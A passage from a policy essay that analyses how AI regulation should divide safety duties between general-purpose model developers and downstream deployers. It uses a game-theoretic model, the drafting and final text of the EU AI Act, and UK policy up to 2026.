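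The finished product earns rβ₁, so the payoffs are:

- Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each contributes 0.25 to safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will still make a tiny profit by doing all the safety work. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49, while the generalist loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

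The damage can be larger. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, and the product ends up exactly at the minimum. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved, so it goes back to investing. The payoffs for several possible rules, with the same equal split, are:

| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
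| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire, provided both companies get a share of the revenue. They also prove that a rule on the specialist can't backfire if it demands at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it.

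Rules on both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Without a regulator, the companies might like to promise each other this extra investment, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Regulation makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

They then added performance as a second attribute and solved 49,686 games with different rules and revenue splits. Rules again backfired when they were slightly too weak and fell mainly on the specialist. Both companies tended to gain when the regulator divided the requirements roughly equally between them.

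The model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly, and that the companies know each other's costs. It also assumes that the specialist can't switch to a more careful supplier, but can make up for any neglect by the generalist if it spends enough. That last assumption favors the use-based view, and is doubtful given how often the downstream repairs to bias failed. Nobody has shown that AI developers have responded to an actual law as the model predicts.

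With those reservations, the game supports Brown's position, in which developers and deployers both have duties, over weak rules on uses alone. A defender of use-based regulation could fairly reply that the rules should be strict, since a strict rule on the specialist alone made the product just as safe as rules on both. But that strict rule also gave the generalist all the profit, so the specialist would do better to leave the market if its costs were any higher than the generalist had allowed for.

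## The EU AI Act: the debate, the report's part in it and the law that followed

While drafting the AI Act, the EU moved between most of the positions in this argument. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 put most of the duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning one used in a listed sensitive area such as recruitment or credit. The provider was the company that developed or commissioned the system and sold it under its own name. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on the intended purpose the provider described in the instructions and sales material, so the developer of a general model could expect few duties.

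The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised this more than a year before it published Brown's paper. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, traced the problem to EU product safety law, which assumes that the manufacturer of a product, such as a dishwasher, knows best how to make it safe. In Edwards's counterexample, an academic publishes a training method online and a start-up uses it to train a model. A cloud company builds the model into a paid service, which a government department buys to deal with the public. The system may become high-risk only at that last step. By then the department may have no access to the model or its training data and no legal right to alter the model, while the original provider can say that it never intended a high-risk use.

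### Drafts and counter-drafts

The governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, first proposed putting the duties downstream. Under a draft from late 2021, anyone who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would have to certify it, but the original developer would not. Edwards welcomed the duty on downstream users but objected to excusing suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which controlled the models and the data.

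The Council's final position, of December 2022, took the opposite approach. Its Article 4b would have applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. But Article 4c would have let a developer avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and didn't have sufficient reason to expect misuse.

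ChatGPT had come out a week earlier, and Parliament, still working on its own version, turned to the models themselves. Its Article 28b, drafted in spring 2023, would have made every developer of a foundation model identify and reduce foreseeable risks, examine its training data for bias, and give downstream companies the documentation they needed to comply. These duties would have applied however the developer released the model, including under an open-source licence. Parliament also proposed to cancel unfair contract terms that a supplier had imposed on a start-up or small company. It adopted this position on 14 June 2023.

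The three institutions then had to agree on one text. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated the joint paper in which they favoured regulating uses. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, under which developers would publish model cards and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them.

The December 2023 deal combined these approaches. All developers of general-purpose AI models would have to document them, and developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce certain risks. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied, but the duties were binding and the Commission could impose fines. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

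### The influence of Brown's paper

Brown's paper appeared fifteen days after Parliament's vote, so it cannot have shaped Article 28b. It could still have affected the negotiations that followed, which the Institute tried to influence. The Institute's autumn briefing for the negotiators, *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), urged them to adopt Article 28b in full and drop Article 4c. The Institute thought Article 4c would let developers use "a standard legal disclaimer" to pass responsibility to downstream companies that could not deal with every risk. Brown makes the same argument, though the argument gives little weight to the good-faith condition.

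The briefing mentions Brown's paper in its introduction, among several publications from that year, and lists it again at the end, but none of the briefing's 87 footnotes cites it. On supply chains, the briefing cites *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), a blog post that the Institute had published in February, four months before Brown's paper. The post had already described the need to "assign the right responsibilities to the best equipped actor". Dunlop was the Institute's contact for the briefing, which may explain why the footnotes cite the post and not the paper.

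The Institute also asked for much more than Brown had. It wanted accredited outsiders to assess every foundation model before wide release, because it considered companies' self-assessments and the audits they commissioned less reliable. It also wanted developers to have to tell regulators when they began a large training run, and to release models in stages. Brown doubted that restrictions on open-source publication would work, but in its briefing the Institute opposed any general open-source exemption and proposed letting a new AI Office grant partial exemptions to models built for public benefit.

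The negotiators dropped Article 4c and created the AI Office, which Parliament had also wanted. They did not require outside approval before release, and they exempted many open models from some of the rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ada in Europe*, an account of its Brussels work, says it helped the EU institutions develop the idea of a stronger AI Office. It makes no such claim for Brown's paper, which it only lists among related publications. None of these documents shows that a negotiator relied on the paper, and the Institute had been calling for rules on foundation models since early 2022. At most, the paper probably gave the Institute's staff a fuller statement of a case they were already making.

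### The final Act and the four principles

The Act comes closest to Brown on transparency. Under Article 53, a model developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, and the type and origin of its training data. This is much of what Brown wanted from model cards and datasheets.

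But the list for customers is shorter than the one for regulators. The AI Office can ask for the developer's evaluation results and, where applicable, its methods for detecting bias in the data. Annex XII includes neither, and Article 53 protects trade secrets. Brown's recruitment software company would therefore be entitled to learn roughly where the training data came from, but perhaps not what the developer found when it tested the model for bias.

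On efficacy, the Act is more cautious than Brown. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm spreading "at scale across the value chain", which was Brown's worry about foundation models, but covers only risks specific to the most capable models. A tendency to favour men for certain jobs would be hard to fit into that definition, because much smaller models share it. Developers of other models must document them but have no general duty to evaluate them for bias or to fix what they find.

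For high-risk uses, the Act places most duties on the company that provides the finished system. The recruitment software company would have to manage risks, check its data, test for accuracy and keep monitoring the product after sale. Brown wanted deployers to have duties too, and the Act gives them some. Employers, as deployers, would have to assign trained people to oversee the system and tell the provider about problems.

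A company's role can also change. Under Article 25, an employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the system's purpose. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. This exception keeps part of the disclaimer that the Institute opposed. It is less harmful here than in Article 4c, because a model developer can't use it to avoid its obligations under Article 53.

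Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of a new general-purpose AI model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Above that, the company takes on a model developer's duties, but only for its own changes. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The rule is easy to apply and spares small companies, but computing power isn't a good measure of risk, since Steed and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning data can strongly affect bias. This weakness matters less in recruitment, where the software company has the high-risk duties anyway.

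Article 25(4) of the Act requires the kind of contract that Brown hoped companies would negotiate. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. The final Act left out Parliament's proposed ban on unfair terms, so a small customer may still have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

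Article 89 does at least let downstream providers report a model developer to the AI Office for breaking the Act, provided they set out the facts and their reasons. This adds to the incentives that Brown wanted regulators to create, and it gives the AI Office information from the companies most likely to notice a fault.

The open-source exemptions lie between Brown's position and the Institute's. A developer that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and instructions under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation for regulators and customers, unless the model poses systemic risk. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Suppliers of other open-source components are exempt from the written agreements, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The exemptions make some sense, since anyone can test a downloaded model. But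 the parameters don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, and the summary may not be detailed enough for a company trying to trace a bias.

### Where the written agreements may fail

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Schnurr (2026) tested Article 25(4) on some realistic supply chains. In the simplest, a company builds a high-risk system on a product like Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on an OpenAI model. Article 25(4) appears to call for an agreement between that company and each of its suppliers. But the company may have no dealings with OpenAI, and in longer chains it may not know who all the suppliers are.

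Schnurr would have each company make an agreement only with its direct suppliers, which would get what they need from their own suppliers. This is more practical, though it relies on every company to pass the information on, and Schnurr concedes that the Act contains almost nothing on what companies further up the chain owe each other. Schnurr would also allow suppliers to rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all CERRE members, were among those that gave the project support or input. Some of them sell the kinds of components whose suppliers would have fewer duties under the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong.

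AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, make these agreements harder still. An agent that screens job applications might combine several models and call on a search engine or another outside service. Schnurr points out that the provider of the outside service may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and that nobody can sign an agreement for a connection that arises only while the agent is running. The models may also behave differently together than they do alone, so documents about each one won't reveal every risk. CERRE's summary of the project, *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), adds that agents have no single fixed purpose, so it is hard to tell when a change of purpose has created new duties.

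Some of the gaps affect ordinary products too. The provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls, but if it uses a model through an API, it usually can't see the developer's logs. The provider must also investigate serious incidents, but the Act's article on incidents doesn't oblige suppliers to help, so the written agreement has to require it. A supplier might prefer to show its most sensitive information to a regulator instead of a customer. Schnurr thinks this could work, but finds no separate legal basis for it in Article 25(4).

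### What applies now

The Act's duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter as postponed. Section 3 includes Article 25, so the requirement for written agreements is postponed too. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission gives the same December 2027 date for Article 27, which is also in Section 3.

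| Rules | Who has the duties | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 53 and 55: documentation and systemic risk | Model developers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment, including Article 25 | Providers, their suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, including Article 25 | Providers, their suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

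For now, the Act regulates the model developer more fully than the companies using its model for recruitment. A software company can ask for the Article 53 documentation but has to bargain for anything more. The later agreements may be more useful. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that when a new company takes over as provider, the original provider will have to share known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing.

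The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. It can demand access to a model and restrict the model's sale, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

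That is a small team to check what the largest AI companies say about their models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Institute's proposal for outside assessment would have addressed this if there were enough qualified assessors.

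The Act is mainly about preventing harm, and people who have been harmed need other laws to get compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove what caused the damage. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely.

A new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and will apply to products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. An injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the finished product, much as the New York court allowed in the exploding bottle case. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination. A woman ranked too low by a biased system would still have to rely on equality or data protection law, and her claim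 would most likely be against the employer.

### The UK since 2023

Britain still has no dedicated AI statute. The Government moved some way towards Brown's position in its February 2024 response to the consultation on its 2023 plan. It accepted that organisations using highly capable general models might be poorly placed to identify and reduce the risks, and that new duties on developers might work better. But it still thought legislating would be premature. The Labour government elected that July said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed.

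The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models but has no statutory power to demand access to them, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Sector regulators still rely on their existing powers. A British recruitment software company that sells its service in the EU can ask its model developer for the documentation that Article 53 requires, and complain to the AI Office if the developer refuses. A company that sells only in Britain has to negotiate for the same information.
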